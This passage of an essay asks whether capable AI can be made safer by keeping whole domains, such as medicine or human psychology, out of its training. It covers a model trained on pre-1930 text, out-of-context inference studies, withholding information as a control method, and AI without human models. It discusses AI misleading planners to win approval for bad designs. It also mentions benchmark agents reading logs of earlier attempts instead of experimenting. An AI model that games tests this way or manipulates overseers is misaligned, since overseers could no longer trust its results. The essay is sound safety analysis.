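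Talkie's gap differs from the one in the medicine example. Talkie has plenty of medical knowledge, though much of it is out of date, and it lacks the later part of every subject. Some subjects, such as computer programming, developed almost entirely later, so Talkie has almost no knowledge of them.

For comparison with talkie, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computing, but on recent web pages. The two models did about equally well at understanding language and working with numbers. The twin did better on knowledge questions, but its lead roughly halved when the researchers dropped questions that nobody could have answered in 1930.

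The similar scores for language and numbers fit the results from models trained without medicine, where losing a large body of knowledge did little harm to unrelated skills. But talkie is still behind on questions it could have answered. It might reason less well because it knows less about the modern world, which would support the interconnection argument. Levine and colleagues suspect it lags for more mundane reasons, because old texts cover a different mix of subjects and computers have trouble reading scanned pages.

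The scanning problem is severe. In a passage from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the software turned the Emerald City into the "Emerald Cit4" and ran other words together. In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary scans reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer scanning software makes fewer mistakes but tends to insert modern facts, which would ruin the experiment. With this many scanning errors, nobody can yet say how much of talkie's remaining deficit, if any, comes from not knowing the modern world.

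### Learning to program from examples

Levine and colleagues then tested whether models that had never read about digital computers could write programs in Python. They took problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, and put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples. Each model got 100 attempts at each problem, which counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct.

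That is a generous way to score. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would solve the problem at least once in 100 attempts with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Even so, the vintage models did far worse than their modern twins. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example.

In the most interesting success, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the original and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues say this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, which undo one another. It might, since people understood both ciphers and subtraction well before 1931, and the model could have applied an old idea in an unfamiliar notation.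 But the model had 100 chances, and one that copies examples with small variations would also make this change occasionally.

The vintage models improved slowly but steadily as they got larger, but it's hard to say how far this would go. Levine and colleagues planned to release a model on the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, in the summer of 2026, but in mid-September it was still listed as a future step on the talkie project's page. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so training it took roughly 15 times as much computing as training talkie. They also estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT. That model would still be far weaker than today's best systems, and there may not be enough old text to go much further.

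The Python test probably underestimates what talkie could learn, because a handful of examples is a poor way to teach anybody programming. Most people who had never heard of a computer would also do badly. A fairer test would give the model a textbook and further training, then ask it for programs unlike any in the book. If it could write them, that would show it can learn programming.

### Leaks and unnoticed gaps

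Talkie's gap is also incomplete. Some later text got past Levine and colleagues' filter, although they describe vintage models as free by construction of the test answers that contaminate modern ones. A 1925 book may have a modern introduction, for instance, or a library may have recorded the wrong date. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. The 13-billion version has also learned something about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

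Yet these facts don't seem to have given the model much understanding of the period. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that when a user asked whether a second world war was coming, the model answered no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* describes another user's test, in which the model predicted a second world war for 1936. A model that had connected its scattered facts would have given neither answer.

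Duvenaud wrote that, as far as the researchers can tell, models like Talkie aren't yet smart enough to work out their own cut-off date. This makes it harder for them to fill the gap without help. A system that treats 1930 as the present has no reason to look for later events, just as the filtered model that interpreted a cold as a lack of heat had no reason to consult a doctor. A more capable model could presumably notice the gap, for example when asked to write Python.

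### Facts that no document states

A gap may also close without a leak, if the remaining text implies what the developers removed. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were still leading models. They gave a city the code name City 50337 and trained models further on documents that each gave the distance between it and a known city. None of the documents identified City 50337.

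A few distances are enough to identify a place. Paris and Lima are both about 5,850 kilometres from New York. If City 50337 is that far from New York and about 3,200 kilometres from Cairo, it can't be Lima, which is more than 12,000 kilometres from Cairo. Two distances usually leave two possible places, and a third shows which is correct.

A person would identify the city by writing down the distances and using a map. For the models, the distances appeared in separate training documents, and the test questions didn't repeat them or let the models write out their reasoning. Even so, a model could identify City 50337 as Paris and use this to answer other questions about the city.

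Treutlein and colleagues found the same ability in other tasks. After training on only the results of individual coin flips, models could identify whether the coin was biased. After training on only the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function, they could describe the function and sometimes compute its inverse. But the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with complicated patterns. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

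Betley, Bao and colleagues extended this to models' own behaviour in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They trained a model to choose the riskier of two options, using no text that described it as a risk-taker. When they asked the model about itself, its answers described it as bold and fond of risk.

These results rightly worry people who want to keep dangerous knowledge out of models, because a developer who deletes every sentence stating a fact may leave many others that imply it. But the results don't show that a model could reconstruct medicine. Earlier training had already given the model a lot of information about Paris, including its location, language and food, so it only had to infer that City 50337 was Paris. Atticus Wang, Joshua Engels and colleagues support this reading in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-of-Context Reasoning* (2025). They found that in many such experiments,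 the extra training added nearly the same adjustment to the model's internal activity whatever the prompt, which pushed it towards a concept it already had.

A system that has learned no medicine has no concept of diabetes, so it would have to form one from hints, such as a novel in which a thirsty character loses weight and a recipe book that warns certain readers about sugar. That is much closer to making a discovery than to identifying a city it already knows about.

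### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

Hassabis has proposed a test of this kind of discovery. As El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) describes it, developers would train a system on all human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity. That theory, which Einstein completed in 1915, explains gravity as an effect of matter curving space and time. According to the column, Hassabis expects an AI to pass within a decade.

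A system that passed by finding general relativity, a theory nobody had yet thought of, would probably get a long way with medicine, a large subject with traces all over the rest of human writing. That would be very bad news for anyone relying on a gap in the system's knowledge that it could learn to fill. We would learn much less from a fail, because almost every human would also fail, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence or couldn't learn medicine from a book.

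Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks language models would fail to learn the missing domain by themselves. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that AI already finds patterns in data and deduces consequences well, or soon will, but that language models have no mechanism for inventing a new explanation. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* sets out his case. Models learn by reducing their prediction errors, and in Einstein's time there was hardly any error to reduce, because Newton's laws worked very well except for a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers blamed the shift on an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan, and Zahavy expects a machine to do the same. That would be reasonable, since the same reasoning had led astronomers to Neptune.

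Zahavy accepts that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's starting assumptions. He doubts that it could reach those assumptions, because he thinks Einstein got there by imagining bodily experience. A person falling freely doesn't feel their own weight, and a physicist in an accelerating lift in space can't tell the acceleration from gravity.

But Einstein proposed in 1907 that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and in 1911 he used this idea to argue that gravity bends light. Both papers would be in the training data of a model trained on everything up to 1911. Hassabis's test therefore gives the model part of the leap that Zahavy considers impossible, though not the later step of treating gravity as curvature. A 1906 cut-off would better test Zahavy's claim.

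Talkie is unsuitable for this test because its training data includes general relativity. A suitable model would need an earlier cut-off, which would leave less text to train on. It would also need a lot of German text, because Einstein published these papers in German. Its data would have to be much cleaner than talkie's, since one modern footnote about Einstein could give away the answer. Talkie's developers failed to filter out text about the United Nations, which was founded after the model's cut-off.

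*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related test of whether an AI can independently rediscover known breakthroughs. The system could request experiments, but only ones that were possible at the time. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) tests existing models on landmark discoveries rewritten as puzzles without the field's technical terms. This takes much less computing than training a new model on old text, but an existing model has usually seen the discovery in its training data, so it may succeed just by recognising the answer.

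Another approach is to invent a world whose rules aren't in any book. ARIA (2026), Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes a benchmark in which AI agents have to find the rules of a hidden simulation. In early runs, agents sometimes tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of experimenting. An agent that does this would probably also get around an enforced gap in its medical knowledge by finding the information in places the developers forgot to screen.

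Current models are already very strong on the part of the task that Zahavy concedes. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a test of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics that would each take a world-class expert most of a day. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved 49. The physicists at first marked several of its correct answers wrong, then found the mistakes in their own solutions. Cutting off internet access changed the scores little.

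The problems tested whether models could apply known methods rather than find new ones. The one that Astra missed required reconstructing a differential equation from a curve. That is a small case of inferring a law from observations, which Hassabis's test requires on a far larger scale. Astra's failure is weak evidence that it lacks this ability, because the problem was also ambiguous and every other model failed it too.

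We also can't infer from the result how Astra would do in a subject it had never read about, since it has evidently read a lot of physics.

### What a far more capable system might infer

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers withholding information as a way to control a very capable AI. He warns that such a system might infer far more from a little data than its developers expect. Even without outside information, it could study its own source code and circuits, which reflect its designers' choices and the physics of their world. He adds that a system with too little information and ability may be useless, while one with more may be able to work around the restriction, and there may be no level in between that is both safe and useful.

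Bostrom's argument is about systems much more intelligent than any person, and he doesn't claim to have evidence of what they could infer. But no amount of intelligence can replace all evidence. Suppose a system has to learn which of 20 plants are poisonous, and knows nothing that makes one combination likelier than another. There are $2^{20}$ combinations, or about a million, so the system needs 20 yes-or-no answers to identify the right one, however intelligent it is.

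In practice, the plants' family relationships and chemistry give clues about which ones are poisonous. If twenty plants fall into four families of five, and each family either shares a poison or lacks it, then testing one plant from each family is enough to classify all twenty. A more capable system is better at noticing such structure, so it needs less evidence, but it always needs some. Bostrom's warning therefore applies more to the causes of heart failure than to the fact that the measles rash begins behind the ears.

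A system could also learn about medicine from evidence outside medical text. One that manages a factory's rota can see that sick leave tends to spread between people at nearby desks over a week or so. It could work out that something passes between them, without knowing the word "infection". To keep it from learning any medicine, the developers would have to hide the sick leave records too, and then it couldn't manage the rota.

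## Could a system that does not understand people be generally intelligent?

A system that manages a factory's rota also learns about the workers, such as that Friday's late shift is hard to fill and that two people never ask to work together. Some tasks involve medicine, but people set nearly all tasks, judge the results and are affected by them. Human psychology is therefore probably the hardest domain to leave out. Some AI safety researchers would most like to leave it out, because a system needs to understand people to deceive them reliably.

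Not understanding humans is different from not understanding minds. An engineer from another planet might know nothing about us but still understand beliefs, goals and mistakes from dealing with its own kind. It could learn about humans as a traveller learns about a foreign country, and few people would deny that it was generally intelligent. A system with no concept of a belief or a goal would be much worse off, because it couldn't make sense of any mind, including its own.

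### Designs that leave people out

A behaviourist genie is a hypothetical AI that models matter and technology very well but minds only crudely. ("Genie" here means an AI that carries out limited tasks on request.) Its developers would approve a list of simple models of people and stop it from using more detailed ones. When designing a railway station, it might treat passengers as particles that walk towards the nearest exit at 1.4 metres a second and slow down in a crowd. That is enough to decide how wide the corridors should be, but not to predict that some passengers will go back for their luggage during a fire.

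Behaviourism limits how well a system can understand minds, including human minds, other AIs and itself. The hope is that the system could still do important technical work but couldn't work out how to manipulate its programmers. Arbital's *Limited AGI*, a page from an online reference work on AI safety, lists behaviourism as one way to limit an AGI, so on this view the system is still an AGI. The limit could be hard to enforce. If humans had to approve every new subject and the system proposed one every second, they couldn't keep up.

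In 2019, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, called for more research on AGI without "human models". They use the term for an AI's models of what people want or approve of, or of how people think and behave. Many safety methods depend on such models because they train the AI on people's judgements to teach it what people want. Kumar and Garrabrant call a system without human models an AGI and do not suggest that it would be less general.

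Besides manipulation, they worry that a bug could reverse the goal of a system built to satisfy human preferences, so that it would try to do what people most want to avoid. The same bug in a system built to solve puzzles would presumably just make it bad at puzzles. They also worry that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

STEM AI, which the safety researcher Evan Hubinger described in 2020, would learn only from abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would inspect its internal activity to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. Hubinger describes it as powerful at these subjects rather than general, and accepts that the restriction could severely limit its uses. But it might still make very valuable discoveries about proteins or manufacturing. It couldn't help make later AI systems respect human wishes,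 because its safety depends on never reasoning about people. It might also design a second AI that did reason about people.

### Why a good-looking design would be better evidence

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine using an AGI to design the transit system for a new city. The developers are fairly confident that the AGI is safe, but not certain. They test it on invented data about an imaginary city, and then on stranger data. Each time it produces sensible-looking routes, with supporting arguments and statistics. The developers then have to decide whether to use it for the real city.

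Planners want a good transit system, but they can only check whether the design looks good to them. An AI with a detailed model of what planners approve of can win approval for a bad design by making its faults hard to notice. Without that model, it could do so only by luck. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a high mark is stronger evidence of understanding if the student studied the subject than if the student studied past papers.

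Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose half of the designs from each system are good. With the system that doesn't model people, the developers approve 90% of the good designs and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 100 designs, they approve 45 good ones and 10 bad ones, so an approved design has an 82% chance of being good. The other system knows what planners like, so they approve 95% of its good designs and 80% of its bad ones. That makes 47.5 good designs and 40 bad ones, so an approved design has a 54% chance of being good.

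But the two systems probably wouldn't produce the same number of good designs. A system that doesn't understand people might save passengers two minutes by sending them through an unlit underpass, and many would drive instead. If understanding passengers raised the share of good designs from 50% to 79%, the developers could trust approved designs from both systems equally. With any larger improvement, they should prefer the system that understands people, even though it is better at misleading the developers. The argument is therefore more convincing for bridges than for buses, because whether a bridge stands up depends much less on psychology.

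Leaving out human models doesn't fully remove the problem. If the developers reject a design, change the system and try again, they may end up with a version whose faults they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker because it operates only when the developers change the system, whereas a system that models the developers' approval can take it into account every time it compares two options.

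### What the task reveals, and three other difficulties

The specification for a transit system contains a lot of information about people. Trip records show that thousands of them travel to the centre at eight in the morning and return at half past five, five days a week. The width of the seats indicates how wide their bodies are, and the limit on braking indicates how easily they fall over. A capable AI system could work out that the passengers sleep at night and work in groups. Its developers could hide all this, but then it would lack the information it needs to design the transit system. As with other epistemic exclusions, people would probably reappear in its model as unexplained patterns.

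Kumar and Garrabrant call these implicit human models, and say that even abstract puzzles reveal a little about whoever designed them. Such indirect knowledge of people may be tolerable if the aim is to prevent manipulation, since a system can know when people commute without knowing how to fool a planner.

They list three other difficulties, one of which is usefulness. Even if a system could prove any theorem or build things atom by atom, people would still have to turn what they want into problems of that kind and then use the results well.

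Specification is another difficulty, because an explicit description of a task usually omits something that people care about. For example, developers who ask for a transport network with the shortest average journey may get one that doesn't serve the hospital. A system that models people could notice the omission, but it is hard to see how a system that doesn't model them could.

Last, modelling people may be the best way to perform well at some tasks, even perfectly specified ones. Developers may also want to copy certain human ways of thinking, which could be hard to do without copying a lot of information about human preferences.

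### Garrabrant and Shah on whether to try

Garrabrant later put more weight on oversight. He thinks developers might learn to look inside an AI and distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but he is much less hopeful that they could distinguish innocent thoughts about people from the beginnings of manipulation. If he is right, a rule against modelling people at all would be easier to enforce than a rule against manipulating them.

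Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, agreed in a discussion with Garrabrant that a system is harder to oversee when its task is close to manipulation. But he is more optimistic about oversight in general, and doubts that an AI could become very capable without learning from people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that an AI can excel at one scientific task without understanding people, but learning to reason about all of science is much harder. Shah thinks that doing so without learning from people might take something like a rerun of evolution, whereas an AI can learn a lot about reasoning from humans fairly easily.

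If he's right, general intelligence might not require an understanding of people, but the cheapest way to build it would still provide one.

They also discussed how a system acquires information about people. Shah argued that it depends mainly on the task, since marketing requires far more knowledge of people than physics does. During the conversation he accepted that feedback matters too, because when people judge a system's reasoning as well as its answers, their judgements carry information about how people think. He guessed that such feedback might increase the information about people in a physics system tenfold (a number he admitted making up), but would make hardly any difference in a marketing system.

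Neither Garrabrant nor Shah expects the approach to work. Garrabrant wants people to investigate it because he isn't satisfied with any of the alternatives, while Shah would rather work on overseeing systems that do model people. Neither sees it as a permanent solution. Shah pointed out that an AI far more intelligent than any human might want resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world and the people in it. It could probably do that quickly, even if people had been kept out of its training.

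### Tasks that would go wrong

Suppose a manager asks a system that does not understand people to keep the production line running through lunch. She wants it to stagger the breaks, but locking the canteen would also keep the line running. She could add rules against locking the canteen and cancelling lunch, but she won't think of everything. People rarely need such rules because they can work out why someone is asking.

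A system that does not understand people could do only part of a teacher's job. A pupil says that 52 − 17 is 45, and then that 63 − 28 is 45. A system that treated him as a faulty calculator could work out that he always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one, and set him exercises on borrowing. But it wouldn't notice that he nods because he is embarrassed to ask again, or that he has stopped trying.

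In negotiation, the system could use game theory, which analyses how rational players should behave. Suppose one person has £100 and offers a share to another, who can accept it or reject it, leaving both with nothing. If the second player cared only about money, they would accept £1. In experiments, people reject offers below about £20 roughly half the time, because they would rather lose the money than accept an insult. The system could learn this rejection rate from data, but it would have more trouble predicting how the rate changes if the offer comes with an apology.

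Much of economics has the same difficulty. Suppose a government announces in October that a tax on new cars will start in January. Sales rise in November and December as buyers try to avoid the tax. A system with data only on how sales had responded to taxes already in force would predict the fall in January but not the rush before it. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas warned more generally that past statistical relationships can break down once a new policy changes what people expect.

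Many jobs depend on understanding people, including most teaching, selling, caring and management. Engineers also spend a good deal of time finding out what their clients want. A system without this understanding quite plausibly couldn't outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If so, it would fail OpenAI's definition of AGI, while a system that lacked only an understanding of medicine would pass. The developers could employ people to turn each request into a technical problem, as some firms do for specialists who never meet a client. That would make the system more useful, but the staff would be supplying the missing understanding.

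### How much does reasoning about minds count for?

Hendrycks and colleagues give "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others know or believe, 2% of their AGI score, the same as geometry. In one sample question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The crisps inside are mouldy, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know, which requires distinguishing what is true from what Mary can see. GPT-4 scored zero on theory of mind and GPT-5 got full marks. Evidently, training a model mainly on human text can teach it at least this much about minds without anyone building in a theory of psychology.

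Hendrycks and colleagues say that other parts of their test cover social intelligence. Common sense includes understanding how others feel, for example, and captioning images includes recognising emotions in faces. A system that didn't understand people might also struggle to explain the aims of the Congress of Vienna or remember the main conflict in a film. If it lost every point for theory of mind (2%), common sense (2%), history (2%), visual perception (4%) and memory for stories and events (3%), but earned every other point, it would still score 87%.

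Cognitive scientists have given the same ability a much larger role. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) names four core domains that humans begin to understand early: number, space, physics and psychology. It calls this early understanding "developmental start-up software" because children build on it when they learn other things. At around three months, babies begin to distinguish characters who hinder others from neutral ones.

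The paper illustrates this with Frostbite, an old Atari game in which the player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes. In an informal test, two of the paper's authors watched an expert play for two minutes, then practiced for at most 20 minutes. They scored about as well as a human expert from an earlier study, or better. An AI system of the time learned only from its own play, over about 924 hours. A person who sees an expert avoid the birds can infer that the expert thinks they are dangerous, while the AI could learn of the danger only by running into them.

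It isn't fair to compare two adults who had presumably played other video games with a program that started from nothing, as the paper partly concedes. But the example shows an important difference between psychology and medicine. Understanding people helps a learner with almost every subject that people teach. For example, a reader who can guess what an author is trying to explain gets more out of a confusing textbook. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, so a system without this understanding might score slightly lower in every subject.

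A system that does not understand people could still learn in other ways. Programs have become superhuman at Go by playing against themselves, and a system can check its own proofs or run experiments. This suggests that a system that doesn't understand people could learn many subjects, but more slowly. Lake and colleagues also write about machines that learn as people do, and don't claim that every intelligent system must do so.

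Their paper also shows why a behaviourist genie's simple models would keep failing. Suppose Ann walks towards a box and Ben blocks her way. A simple rule could classify this as hindering. But if the box contains something harmful and Ann doesn't know, Ben is helping her. If she knows and wants it anyway, he is interfering for her own good. The rule needs another exception for each new case, while a model that includes what Ann wants and believes covers them all. The developers of a behaviourist genie would have to either keep adding exceptions or use the kind of model they were trying to exclude.

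### Why autism is a poor comparison

Some people might cite autism as a human example of general intelligence without an understanding of other minds. The idea comes largely from a 1985 experiment by Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith. Children watched a doll, Sally, put a marble in a basket and leave. Another doll, Anne, then moved the marble to a box. When the experimenters asked where Sally would look for her marble, 16 of 20 autistic children pointed to the box. Most of the other children correctly chose the basket, including 12 of 14 with Down's syndrome.

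That result doesn't support the claim that autistic people in general can't understand minds. Four of the 20 autistic children passed, and many autistic people pass such tests. Language skills matter a great deal, and non-autistic deaf children who learn to sign late also tend to pass late. In a 2019 review, Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau argued that some of the original findings had failed to replicate and that scores on different tests of theory of mind correlate poorly.

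Non-autistic people often misread autistic people too. Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, calls this the double empathy problem. He argues that some of what looks like one person's deficit is a mismatch between two people.

Autistic people differ widely in intellectual ability and in how easily they read others. But there is no good evidence that they generally lack the concepts of belief and desire, which an extreme version of the behaviourist genie would lack. So we can't tell from their abilities whether a mind could be generally intelligent without those concepts. No other group discussed so far comes close to lacking all understanding of people either. Even some people with severe aphasia can work out what someone else believes.

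### No separate part to weaken

According to Arbital, developers probably couldn't limit a general system's ability in just one domain. Such a system doesn't have separate hand-built modules for thinking about cars and planes, so developers can't simply build one module to a lower standard. Its abilities in particular domains often come from more general abilities.

An understanding of psychology seems especially likely to come from general abilities. Lake and colleagues favour the theory that people understand each other by running their own planning in reverse. Suppose a woman walks past a shop five minutes from her home to one fifteen minutes away. If she only wanted milk, which both sell, the nearer shop would have saved her twenty minutes on the round trip, so she probably wants something that only the farther one sells. A system that plans routes can already calculate how long each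 trip takes and which shop best serves each goal. To infer her goal, it only has to apply those calculations to somebody else. Preventing it from doing so without making it worse at planning could be as difficult as preventing a mathematician from working out one fact about the number 333.

However, being able to plan doesn't give a system knowledge of what people want, what frightens them or what they find insulting. Those are closer to ordinary facts, and experiments show that developers can keep most of a domain's facts out of a network by filtering its pretraining data, even if the network has no separate modules. So they might be able to build a system that, like the engineer from another planet, could reason about goals in the abstract but knew very little about human ones.

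None of the filtering experiments described earlier tried to remove information about people. That would be far harder than filtering out medicine, because people appear in nearly everything they write. Even physics textbooks include warnings about mistakes readers are likely to make. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training an AI in a virtual world, where it would be much less likely to learn about people than it would from human text and video. But the AI would then have to do without the material that gave language models most of their knowledge.

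### Limiting autonomy or intelligence instead

Developers who worry about a powerful AI could limit its autonomy or intelligence instead of its generality. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues that this combination makes it dangerous, and that developers should build tools that lack at least one of the three. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A personal assistant could be autonomous and general but not very capable, and a system that only answers questions could be general and capable but not autonomous.

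Aguirre would use the law to encourage this. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm the systems caused, even if the developers weren't at fault. Developers who could show that a system was weak, narrow or passive could qualify for an exemption.

Aguirre's definition of full AGI requires a system to do roughly all human intellectual tasks at the level of top experts or better, so a system that didn't understand people would fall short. That doesn't mean it should get the exemption for narrow systems. An AI that could do most of science and engineering would be far broader than a self-driving car, and could design a weapon without understanding anyone. Aguirre also warns that pushing one of the three properties very far tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a highly general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous.

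Limiting a system's autonomy has a big advantage over keeping it from understanding people. A passive system could still explain fractions to a confused pupil, advise a negotiator or predict the rush to buy cars before a tax takes effect. But limiting autonomy would do less to prevent manipulation, because a system that understands people well can mislead them even if it can only answer questions.
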